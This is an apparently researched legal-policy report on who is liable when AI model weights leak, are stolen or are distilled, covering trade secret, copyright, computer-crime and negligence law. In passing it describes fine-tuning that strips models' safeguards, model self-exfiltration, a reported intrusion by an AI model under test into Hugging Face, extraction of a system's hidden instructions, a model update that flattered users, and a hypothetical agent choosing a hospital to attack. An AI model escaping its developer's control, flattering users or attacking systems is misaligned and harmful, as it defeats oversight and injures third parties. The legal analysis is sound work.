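# Legal responsibility for leaked or stolen AI model weights and for autonomous cyber operations

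## What happens when model weights get out, and who might have to answer for it?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They are stored in files, and a computer that has those files can use the weights to calculate answers to questions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. If those weights get out, people the company has never dealt with can run the model too, and some may use it to commit crimes.

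It is unsettled who is legally responsible when model weights leak or are stolen, and several bodies of law may apply. The developer may have claims against whoever took the weights, and the victim of a later crime may have claims against the developer. Prosecutors and regulators also have powers to act. If the harm crosses a border, one state may hold another responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when software picks the victim, because international law developed around human decisions and identifiable states. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over many steps to pursue a goal, can now break into computers without a human approving each step.

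### Why a copy is enough

Running a model costs far less than training one. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, according to RAND, would need only two things besides the weights. One is computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a US cent for roughly 750 words of text. The other is the architecture, the plan of the model's structure before training. That plan is small, many employees know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in the memory of rented machines, similarly puts a competitor's marginal cost of reusing, altering or selling access to a copied model at close to nothing.

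Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without most of the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's servers, and whoever runs a copy elsewhere can leave them out. Others are behaviours trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a crime, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder.

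A partial answer is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. Filtering looks less promising for computer intrusion than for biology, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list how to separate the two as an open problem.

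No one can recall every copy of a model's weights once they have spread. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights, which had reached over three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete files, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies on private disks, and court orders have the same limit. Courts can still punish people or make them pay compensation, but they probably cannot restore the developer's control.

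### Five events that look alike

Outsiders can obtain a model's weights, or the abilities those weights hold, in five ways. These ways differ in who agreed to what and in whether anyone took a file, and both differences matter legally.

Weights leak when someone with access discloses them, making them available outside the developer's control. A leak of documents is much less serious. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left details of an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. Readers learned about the model but could not run it.

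In a theft, someone inside or outside the company copies the weights without any right to take them. Theft differs from unauthorised use. Davies (2026) reported for Euronews that members of a private online forum had gained access through an outside vendor to Mythos, an Anthropic model then too sensitive for public release. They could query Mythos only while their access lasted, whereas a thief with the weights would not depend on Anthropic's servers.

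Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, so there may be no human thief to sue or prosecute. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure that hosts them as scenarios to model and test rather than as an established kind of theft. An AI agent breaking into somebody else's computers is a separate problem, and CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported an actual intrusion of this kind by a model under test.

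In distillation, a rival sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns of millions of queries. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on such campaigns by companies in China. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) since 2024. The rival gets an imitation of the model's abilities but never holds its weights, so although people often call this theft, the legal claim differs from one over stolen weights.

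The fifth event is deliberate open release, in which the developer publishes the weights itself. Moonshot AI did this in 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer can publish weights and still keep some rights over them; *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that the model's licence is restrictive. A stranger can misuse published weights as easily as leaked ones, but the developer chose to release them and could test them first with that in mind. A developer that expected to keep a model behind its own filters may never have prepared it for use without them.

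### The two known leaks

Both well-known cases are leaks, and neither produced a court ruling on who pays for later harm. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered it to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a downloadable copy on the message board 4chan, and it spread from there, as The Verge Today recounts. Meta sent copyright notices to get copies and download tools taken off the web. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask how it had assessed the risk. No lawsuit or prosecution of the leaker is publicly known. That July Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the next version, on its own terms.

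The other leak involved a model from Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 the model appeared as "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. He did not demand its removal, and suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. Again, no lawsuit is publicly known.

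RAND cited both episodes when it wrote that a leading model had irreversibly leaked in "at least one known case (and arguably two)." They offer little guidance as legal precedents, because Meta was already giving LLaMA to outsiders, Mistral's model was an old one, and neither company seems to have had much to gain from a trial. A developer that lost an unreleased model with serious hacking abilities would have more reason to go to court, and so would the people the model harmed.

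### What anyone knows about theft

Experts assessed the theft of weights, as opposed to leaks, well before any theft became public. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and six national security officials. It compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* counts as nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using compromised credentials. RAND included a method if real attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that were not public. It then estimated which of five classes of attacker could manage each method, and described five levels of security. The estimates are rough averages of informed opinion about what attackers could do, and most experts scored only a minority of the methods.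 They do not measure how often thefts occur.

Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may still have occurred, since a government that stole a model would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the company might not notice. Bengio and colleagues also found that some developers had committed to stopping theft by criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment to protect their models.

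The nearest thing to a confirmed theft came in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, a Californian company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins. In the first, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials. In the second, they came through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines on 24 October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) explicitly lists weights among the affected data, and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies unfinished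 weights belonging to a few customers.

The details are less clear than the headlines suggest. Claims Journal ties the incomplete models to the first break-in, while Greig puts the loss of datasets and "other AI-related data" in the second. According to 杨, the criminals wanted access tokens they could resell to people who want cheap use of AI models, so the weights may have been incidental. None of these accounts describes anyone running or posting the unfinished models. By the company's own account, outsiders reached private weights, but they did not steal a finished leading model, which is the scenario RAND had in mind.

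Fireworks also shows how the problem has changed since 2024, when RAND wrote its advice for the companies that build leading models. *CloakLM* stresses that models in daily use run on rented chips and in shared data centres, which means more businesses could lose them. Gekker and colleagues, whose team includes two of the people who wrote RAND's advice, now count the AI system itself among the possible attackers. Their top ten priorities still include tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, which suggests that the strongest protections are some way off. Several of the team work for a firm that sells AI security testing, a conflict of interest they disclose. Meanwhile, laws have begun to impose duties to guard weights.

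### An example case

No real incident has yet gone all the way from leaked or stolen weights to a harmed third party, so this example is hypothetical. A developer in California has trained a powerful model but not released it. A contractor who works with the developer's systems copies the weights and posts them on a public file-hosting site. A criminal gang in State B downloads a copy, removes the model's safeguards, and runs it as an AI agent on servers rented from a company in State C. The gang tells the agent to make money by breaking into organisations, but doesn't name a target. The agent itself picks a hospital in State D and disables its computers, costing the hospital $40 million.

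The contractor's conduct falls under two of the five headings. Copying the weights without permission is theft, even when an insider does it, and posting them is a leak.

The hospital could sue several parties, but those most to blame are the least likely to compensate it. The gang committed the attack, but it may be anonymous and out of reach. The contractor started the chain of events but almost certainly does not have $40 million. The developer probably does, though it never meant to release the weights and is itself a victim. The site that hosted the files and the company that rented out the servers both supplied something the attack needed, perhaps without knowing it. State D might also complain to State B, where the gang lives, or to State C, where the servers are, and conceivably to the United States, where the weights came from.

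The example case leaves open how carefully the developer guarded the weights and what State B knew about the gang or had to do with it, because much depends on these facts. Even if both were known, the chain of parties involved would be long. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes, and Casper and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the number of parties, often in different countries, that handle such a model. In the example case there are at least three, and none of them makes the final choice.

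### The kinds of liability

Within a single country, one event can lead to all three main forms of legal responsibility, which are civil, criminal and regulatory. Civil liability lets one party sue another, usually for money, and in most American civil cases the claimant must show that its account is more likely true than not. Criminal liability lets the state prosecute and punish with fines or prison, and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regulatory liability arises when a public authority enforces a business's statutory duties, such as reporting an incident. A regulator can often act before anyone has suffered harm, but the penalty generally goes to the government rather than the victim.

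Most civil claims over accidental harm rest on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Causation is often hard to prove when a third person's crime comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm (an "intervening crime"). Under strict liability, the defendant is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts have long applied strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

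Different rules apply between states, and they come from treaties and customary international law. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Customary law binds states without a treaty, because they follow a practice and accept it as law. Both apply mainly to states, so a hospital cannot ordinarily take a foreign gang to an international court. Its government may be able to bring a complaint against another government, mainly on one of two grounds. The first is attribution, which means that the gang's conduct legally counts as the other state's own. The second is a breach of due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from its territory. A government can breach that duty even if it had no part in the attack.

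## What can the developer do against those who took or copied the weights?

If the developer in the example case soon discovers that the contractor took its weights, it will want to stop the copies from spreading and then recover its losses. In the United States, it can sue under trade secret, copyright, contract and computer intrusion law, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Trade secret law fits stolen weights best, but it offers much less protection once the files are public.

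### Weights as trade secrets

Almost every US state has adopted a model statute that protects trade secrets (valuable secret information), and since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let owners sue in federal court. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes the two laws as nearly identical in substance. The developer must prove that the weights have economic value because rivals don't know them and can't readily work them out, and that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. It must also prove misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not independent discovery or reverse engineering (taking apart a lawfully obtained product to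 learn how it works).

Weights that a company has kept private should meet the definition. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* compares them to compiled software and concludes that they meet it "comfortably". The model in the example case is unreleased, but the Act also covers secrets behind products that the owner only intends to sell.

A developer can also specify its weights exactly, because a weights file is a list of numbers. Many trade secret suits fail because the claimant describes the secret too vaguely. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to throw out a $64 million verdict against the tyre maker Goodyear. The claimant had described some of its secrets too vaguely, had already published others, and could not show that Goodyear had used them. Perko (2025), in *A 2025 AI and Trade Secret Law Retrospective*,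 infers that a phrase such as "our proprietary machine learning model" would probably be too vague, and lists exact weight values among the details an owner should specify. If the developer can obtain a suspect copy, its experts can compare it with the original file.

The defendant would probably attack the developer's security instead. The Act requires only reasonable measures, but a company whose contractor copied its most valuable files without triggering an alarm would have to explain why its measures were reasonable.

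A developer that wins can get an injunction (a court order against further use or disclosure) and compensation for its losses and the defendant's gains. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order officers to seize property without warning its holder, to stop a secret from spreading. Seizure could be the most valuable remedy while the only stolen copy is on the contractor's laptop, because after that the developer is left with a strong claim against somebody who can't pay.

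Leakers sometimes present themselves as whistleblowers. The Act gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes in confidence to officials or lawyers. Under the text on Justia, an employer whose contracts don't mention this immunity cannot collect the extra damages or its legal fees. The immunity does not cover posting files for anyone to download. Sprankling argues that the law should also allow disclosures that protect human health and safety, in narrow circumstances. A contractor who published a model they thought dangerous would still struggle to show that doing so protected anyone.

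### What publication changes

A trade secret ends when it becomes generally known to the people who could profit from it, which does not always happen as soon as it is posted online. Sprankling cites *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a dispute over a DVD-decryption program, in which a California appeals court accepted that a secret could survive if the posting was "sufficiently obscure or transient". The program had already spread widely, and the court refused to uphold an injunction against a man who had reposted it. If the file-hosting site deletes the developer's weights within an hour, the developer can plausibly argue that they are still secret, but that argument would be hard to make after thousands of downloads.

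The contractor remains liable either way, because the weights were secret when he disclosed them. People who download them later can argue in their defence that the weights were no longer secret by then and that they had no reason to know of the theft. Neither argument helps someone who buys the files from the thief in private. The Virginia Law Review essay *Cyber Vulnerabilities as Trade Secrets* cites a 2005 federal prosecution in New York of a man who had tried to resell leaked Microsoft source code through his website. The judge let the charges proceed even though the code was already circulating.

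The gang in State B would have trouble claiming innocence, since it took an unreleased model from an anonymous posting. A small company that downloads a renamed and altered copy months later is a more sympathetic defendant. When Mistral's model appeared under the name "miqu", its users could only guess where it came from. Beck Reed Riden describes a similar problem, in which a startup builds on a published model without knowing that the model's maker copied a rival's model, and finds it unclear when such a user should start asking questions. The developer can end a user's ignorance by sending a warning letter, but the letter will not make the weights secret again.

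### Copyright and takedown notices

Copyright would be the natural tool after a leak, because it does not depend on secrecy and it binds people who have no contract with the developer. An owner can also use it without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a hosting site is generally protected from liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes a file after a proper notice from the copyright owner. The uploader may send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued.

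To sue for copyright infringement, the developer would have to show that it owns a copyright, and it's disputed whether anyone can own one in weights. American copyright protects original works by human authors, but no engineer picks the individual numbers in a model. A training algorithm adjusts them automatically to reduce the model's errors on its training data. Sprankling explains that works generated solely by AI get no copyright under current law. That rule concerns what models produce, but the same reasoning could apply to the weights themselves. The cost of training does not help, because the US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that labour without creativity earns no copyright. Copyright also excludes methods and systems, and an opponent could argue that weights are purely functional.

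The developer can reasonably answer that its engineers chose the data, the architecture, the training objectives and many settings, and that courts protect creative selection and arrangement. The Copyright Act also protects computer programs, including machine code that a compiler generates automatically from what a programmer wrote. The developer's argument depends on how much of the engineers' creativity survives in the weights. The compiler analogy looks weak because a compiler translates a human text by fixed rules, whereas training draws mostly on text that other people wrote and produces results that surprise the engineers themselves. A court might still find enough human choice in the whole process, but no American court appears to have decided the point.

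Claiming copyright in weights could also weaken a developer's position in other lawsuits. Authors have sued AI companies for copying their books, and OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of what they learn from. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned three leading models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. A defendant could use such results to argue that novelists own part of what the developer claims as its own work.

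A takedown notice may work even if it is unclear whether the developer owns a copyright in the weights, because a hosting site has little reason to defend a stranger's upload. Meta's notices over LLaMA got some copies removed without settling that question. But a sender who knowingly misrepresents its rights can owe damages, and sites in countries without a notice-and-takedown system may ignore the notice.

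### Contracts with insiders

The contractor almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement. To win a claim for breach of contract, the developer has to prove that the agreement was valid, that the contractor breached it and that the breach caused a loss. It doesn't have to prove that the weights meet the statutory definition of a trade secret, although a typical agreement excludes information that was already public. California's trade secret statute displaces many overlapping claims but not contract claims, so the developer can sue for both breach of contract and trade secret misappropriation.

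Contract law binds only the people who made the contract. The researchers who applied to Meta for LLaMA had accepted its terms, but people who found the files on 4chan had not. The developer can also collect only what the defendant can pay, and courts do not normally add punitive damages for a broken promise. The developer would do better if the person who took the weights was a contractor from an outside firm that had promised to protect them, since that firm might have insurance. However, agreements between businesses often cap such liability, and a cap based on the fees for a small job could be a tiny fraction of the model's value.

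### Why computer-crime law often misses insiders

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. It allows criminal charges, and sometimes civil suits, against anyone who enters a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". Intruders who break in from outside fit the first phrase well, and so would the people who used internal credentials to get into Fireworks AI. (Whether the Act also applies to a developer whose own agent breaks into computers is a separate problem.)

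Insiders are harder to pursue under the Act because of the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a user does so only by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them. An insider who is allowed into that part does not commit a federal computer crime merely by entering it with a bad motive or in breach of a workplace rule.

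In October 2025 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit applied this test in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*. According to Perko, Nicole Durenleau, a manager at a debt-collection firm, was at home with COVID-19 and needed access to work systems. She asked a colleague to open a spreadsheet of her passwords, and the colleague emailed it to her, which broke company policy. The firm later sued under both the hacking statute and the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It lost the hacking claim because, in the court's words, "the gates were up".

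In the example case, the result of the test depends on the contractor's permissions. If his own account could open the folder that held the weights, copying them was probably not an offence under the "exceeds authorized access" provision, even if his contract clearly forbade it. It probably was an offence if he used an administrator's password without permission or got around a technical barrier. Restricting access to the weights therefore improves a developer's legal position as well as its security. Even then, a civil claim may be worth little, because the Court in *Van Buren* read "damage" and "loss" in the Act to mean technological harm, such as corrupted files. The developer might recover the cost of its investigation but not the value of the model.

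Durenleau's employer also lost its trade secret claim. The court held that the passwords had no independent economic value, because they only gave access to valuable information and the firm could change them in seconds. This reasoning helps owners of weights, because weights are valuable in themselves and the owner cannot cancel them after a theft.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors can charge a thief under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which contains two main offences. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison for an individual. The prosecution must prove that the defendant meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent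 connected with one.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, tested both offences on AI technology. Ding, who joined Google in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022, while a Chinese company, Rongshu, was offering to make him its chief technology officer. He then founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) says the files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges therefore concerned technology for training large models, not the weights of a finished model.

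In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of each offence. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August. He found that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove Ding's intent or knowledge. Ding had praised Chinese industrial policy to investors and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the city of Shanghai. Chhabria thought this suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

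The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Business Today puts at $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts at $2,500. The prison term exceeded the recommended range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for the offence, according to Rosen (2026), in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

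The range is surprisingly low for secrets at the heart of Google's AI business. Federal sentencing guidelines base the range for theft largely on financial loss, so a low range suggests that prosecutors established little loss. Google still had its files and could keep using them. Peter Williams, an insider at a US defence contractor, was sentenced to 87 months in 2026 for selling parts of hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Sentenced to 87 Months for Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*. The court also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million.

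The contractor in the example case might get a longer sentence than Ding, because publication destroys a secret's value and the guidelines allow a judge to consider what the secret cost to develop. But he may have a defence that Ding lacked if he posted the weights for free, out of spite or principle. Prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that he meant somebody to benefit economically. They could point to the businesses that would obviously download the files, but his lawyer would reply that foreseeing a benefit is different from intending it.

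### Distillation

Most of these claims fit distillation less well, because a company that distils a model never takes the weights. According to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI's September 2026 advisory called distillation the core of the six Chinese companies' AI development strategy, and the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. A court would still have to decide whether the distillation campaigns were illegal, and Beck Reed Riden knows of no published decision directly on point.

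Distillation can be defended as lawful reverse engineering. Anyone may buy a product, study how it behaves and build a competitor, and a distiller likewise pays for access to a model and studies its answers. The owner can reply that it sold only individual answers, so that it could keep the model private.

The developer's best precedent against distillation is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although anyone could lawfully look up a single quote, the court held that taking so many by machine might count as improper means, and compared it to photographing a secret from the air. The analogy with distillation is good but incomplete, because the bot rebuilt part of an existing database, while a distiller collects answers that the model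 generates on request and uses them to train different weights.

OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued another, Pathway Medical, accusing it of tricking OpenEvidence's system into revealing hidden instructions. Pathway replied that this was lawful reverse engineering. The court might have ruled on that defense, but Perko reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025.

Contract law gives the developer a simpler claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, so a customer who does so breaks the agreement. Beck Reed Riden considers it an open question whether that breach also turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The false accounts would help Anthropic in court,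 especially if it had already banned the companies and they came back under other names. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that a business broke the hacking statute by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook expressly revoked its permission. Copyright looks least useful, since a model's answers may have no human author.

The owner would also have to prove what the other company did with the answers. Developers legitimately use rival models to test their own, and from outside this can look the same as collecting training data. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice. If American rivals distil each other's models, a court may hesitate to call distillation improper in itself. Axios reported that the White House's plans in April 2026, which did not depend on lawsuits,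 were to share intelligence on the campaigns with US companies and help them develop defences.

### Thieves abroad and foreign governments

American trade secret law can apply to conduct abroad if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the theft. Motorola used this rule against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia who took thousands of documents with them. A jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million in 2020, which the judge later reduced. In 2024 an appeals court accepted that damages could cover worldwide sales, because Hytera had promoted the products at US trade shows. Redesigning the radios did not help Hytera, because the trial court found that they were still substantially like the stolen technology. A court would probably treat a fine-tuned version of stolen weights the same way, even if the person who made it called it a new model.

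In the example case, the contractor copied the weights in California, so the American connection is easy to prove. But unlike Hytera, which had a business to protect, the gang has no American sales to lose and probably no assets that a court could seize.

If the thief is a foreign government, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 bars a civil suit in American courts unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity, and another covers some wrongful acts that cause injury in the United States. Neither has worked well against state hacking. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Ethiopia over spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because the wrong had not taken place entirely within the United States. In 2020 another appeals court held Qatar immune from a suit by Elliott Broidy, an American businessman who accused it of hacking his emails and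 stealing trade secrets. The court reasoned that such spying was not commercial. The developer would have a better argument if a government stole weights to sell access to the model, but the developer would still have to show that the suit was based on the commercial activity and not on the spying. This immunity only keeps the claim out of national courts and does not settle whether the espionage broke international law.

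State-owned companies have less protection. Prosecutors charged the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, with economic espionage over the theft of industrial secrets, and it claimed immunity. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the Pangang companies had not shown that they were instrumentalities of the Chinese state under the immunity statute. The Economic Espionage Act defines a foreign instrumentality more broadly, to include any firm that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *§1839. Definitions*, 2021). A company's ties to a government can therefore be close enough to support an espionage charge without qualifying it for immunity. Even so, the government dropped the Pangang case in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, which adds that criminal courts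 are often the hardest place to get a result against foreign competitors.

The US government has turned to sanctions instead. It first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, against the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. In October it sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such sanctions hurt a company that wants American capital, but they would have little effect on a criminal gang and do not compensate the owner.

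### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that briefly seemed likely to make sending powerful weights abroad without a licence an offence in itself. The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A contractor who sent such weights to a foreign server could have faced an export charge, and prosecutors would not have had to prove trade secret theft or unauthorised access. But the rule exempted published weights, so a contractor who posted the weights publicly might have argued that he had published them by doing so.

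On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not formally repeal the rule, but while that policy stands, 4E091 has no practical force against someone who leaks or steals weights. A new rule could restore a similar control, but punishing the exporter would not recover the weights.

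### Who gets the money

Nearly all of these powers belong to the developer or the government. The hospital in State D never owned the trade secret, has no copyright in the weights and made no contract with the contractor. Fines go to the US government. Restitution for the theft goes to victims it directly harmed, and the hospital would have trouble qualifying because a different group of criminals attacked it later, with software that picked the target itself. If the developer won $40 million, it would have no duty to share any of it with the hospital.

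The hospital can sue the gang for breaking into its computers, if it can find the gang. Otherwise the developer is the obvious defendant. To win its own trade secret claim against the contractor, the developer has to show in detail how it guarded the weights, and the hospital may be able to use some of that evidence against the developer.

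## Can victims sue a developer for guarding its weights carelessly?

The hospital would sue the developer for negligence and would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Strict and product liability, which do not depend on carelessness, raise separate problems. No American court appears to have decided a negligence claim over stolen weights. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the first large batch of injury suits over general-purpose AI models has only recently reached judges. Several of those suits concern chatbots and suicide. Lawyers on both sides would therefore argue from cases about other things that people failed to secure, mainly cars, guns and personal records.

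Suppose California law applies, since the developer kept the weights there. A judge decides whether a duty exists, and a jury normally decides the rest, unless the judge thinks the evidence allows only one answer. The stage at which a claim fails matters a great deal, because if the hospital's claim survives the developer's early objections, it can demand the developer's internal records and has a good chance of a settlement.

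### Does a developer owe strangers any care?

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. They think developers can already be liable for carelessness in storing a model, as well as in building or releasing one. But they call a specific duty to secure the weights of high-risk models only "plausible", and list it as a topic for further research.

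The developer would answer that people do not normally have to protect strangers from criminals. According to Robertson's *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, defendants in such cases typically argue both that they had no duty to step in and that the crime, not their own carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm. California's highest court confirmed in 2021 that a defendant who did not create a danger has no duty to protect others from it unless some special relationship exists. The developer and the hospital had no relationship, so the hospital has to argue that the developer created the danger by training a model that can break into computers and leaving it within a contractor's reach. The developer would reply that a model on its own servers endangered nobody until the contractor took it.

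Courts have disagreed in much the same way about keys left in cars. A Mrs Stanley left her key in a car on a public street, and a thief took the car and injured someone by driving badly. The Supreme Court of California accepted that she had been careless about her own property, but held that she had owed the injured person no duty to guard against the thief. A developer can use this reasoning to argue that its lax security was a failure to protect its own business.

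California judges later made an exception for bulldozers, heavy trucks and similar machines, because a thief who cannot handle one is especially likely to hurt somebody. Magistrate Judge James (2018), in *Lopez et al v. United States of America*, thought the exception could extend to guns. According to the complaint, an immigration officer had left a pistol and loaded magazines in an unlocked bag in a rental car in San Francisco. Two weeks later a gang member used the stolen pistol to kill Antonio Ramos in Oakland. James refused to dismiss the family's claim, citing the agency's history of losing guns and a widely reported killing with another stolen government gun earlier in the year Ramos died.

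Much therefore depends on whether a judge thinks the model is more like a family car or a bulldozer. An assistant that mostly writes emails and code is closer to the car. A model the developer had held back because it was too good at hacking would be closer to the bulldozer, and the developer's own safety documents could be the hospital's best evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI companies' public warnings to have a similar effect, since a company that has acknowledged a form of misuse will struggle to call it unforeseeable.

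Even when harm is foreseeable, a California judge can refuse to recognise a duty on policy grounds. The factors, which come from the 1968 case *Rowland v. Christian*, include how closely the conduct is connected with the injury, how blameworthy it was, how heavily a duty would burden defendants and the community, and whether insurance is available. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that it is not publicly clear whether leading developers carry insurance for such harm. Distance also weakens the hospital's claim, because the hospital is in another country. After a thief took a car from an Avis rental lot and hit another driver, a California appeals court held that any duty would not have covered an accident that happened a week later in another county, during a police chase.

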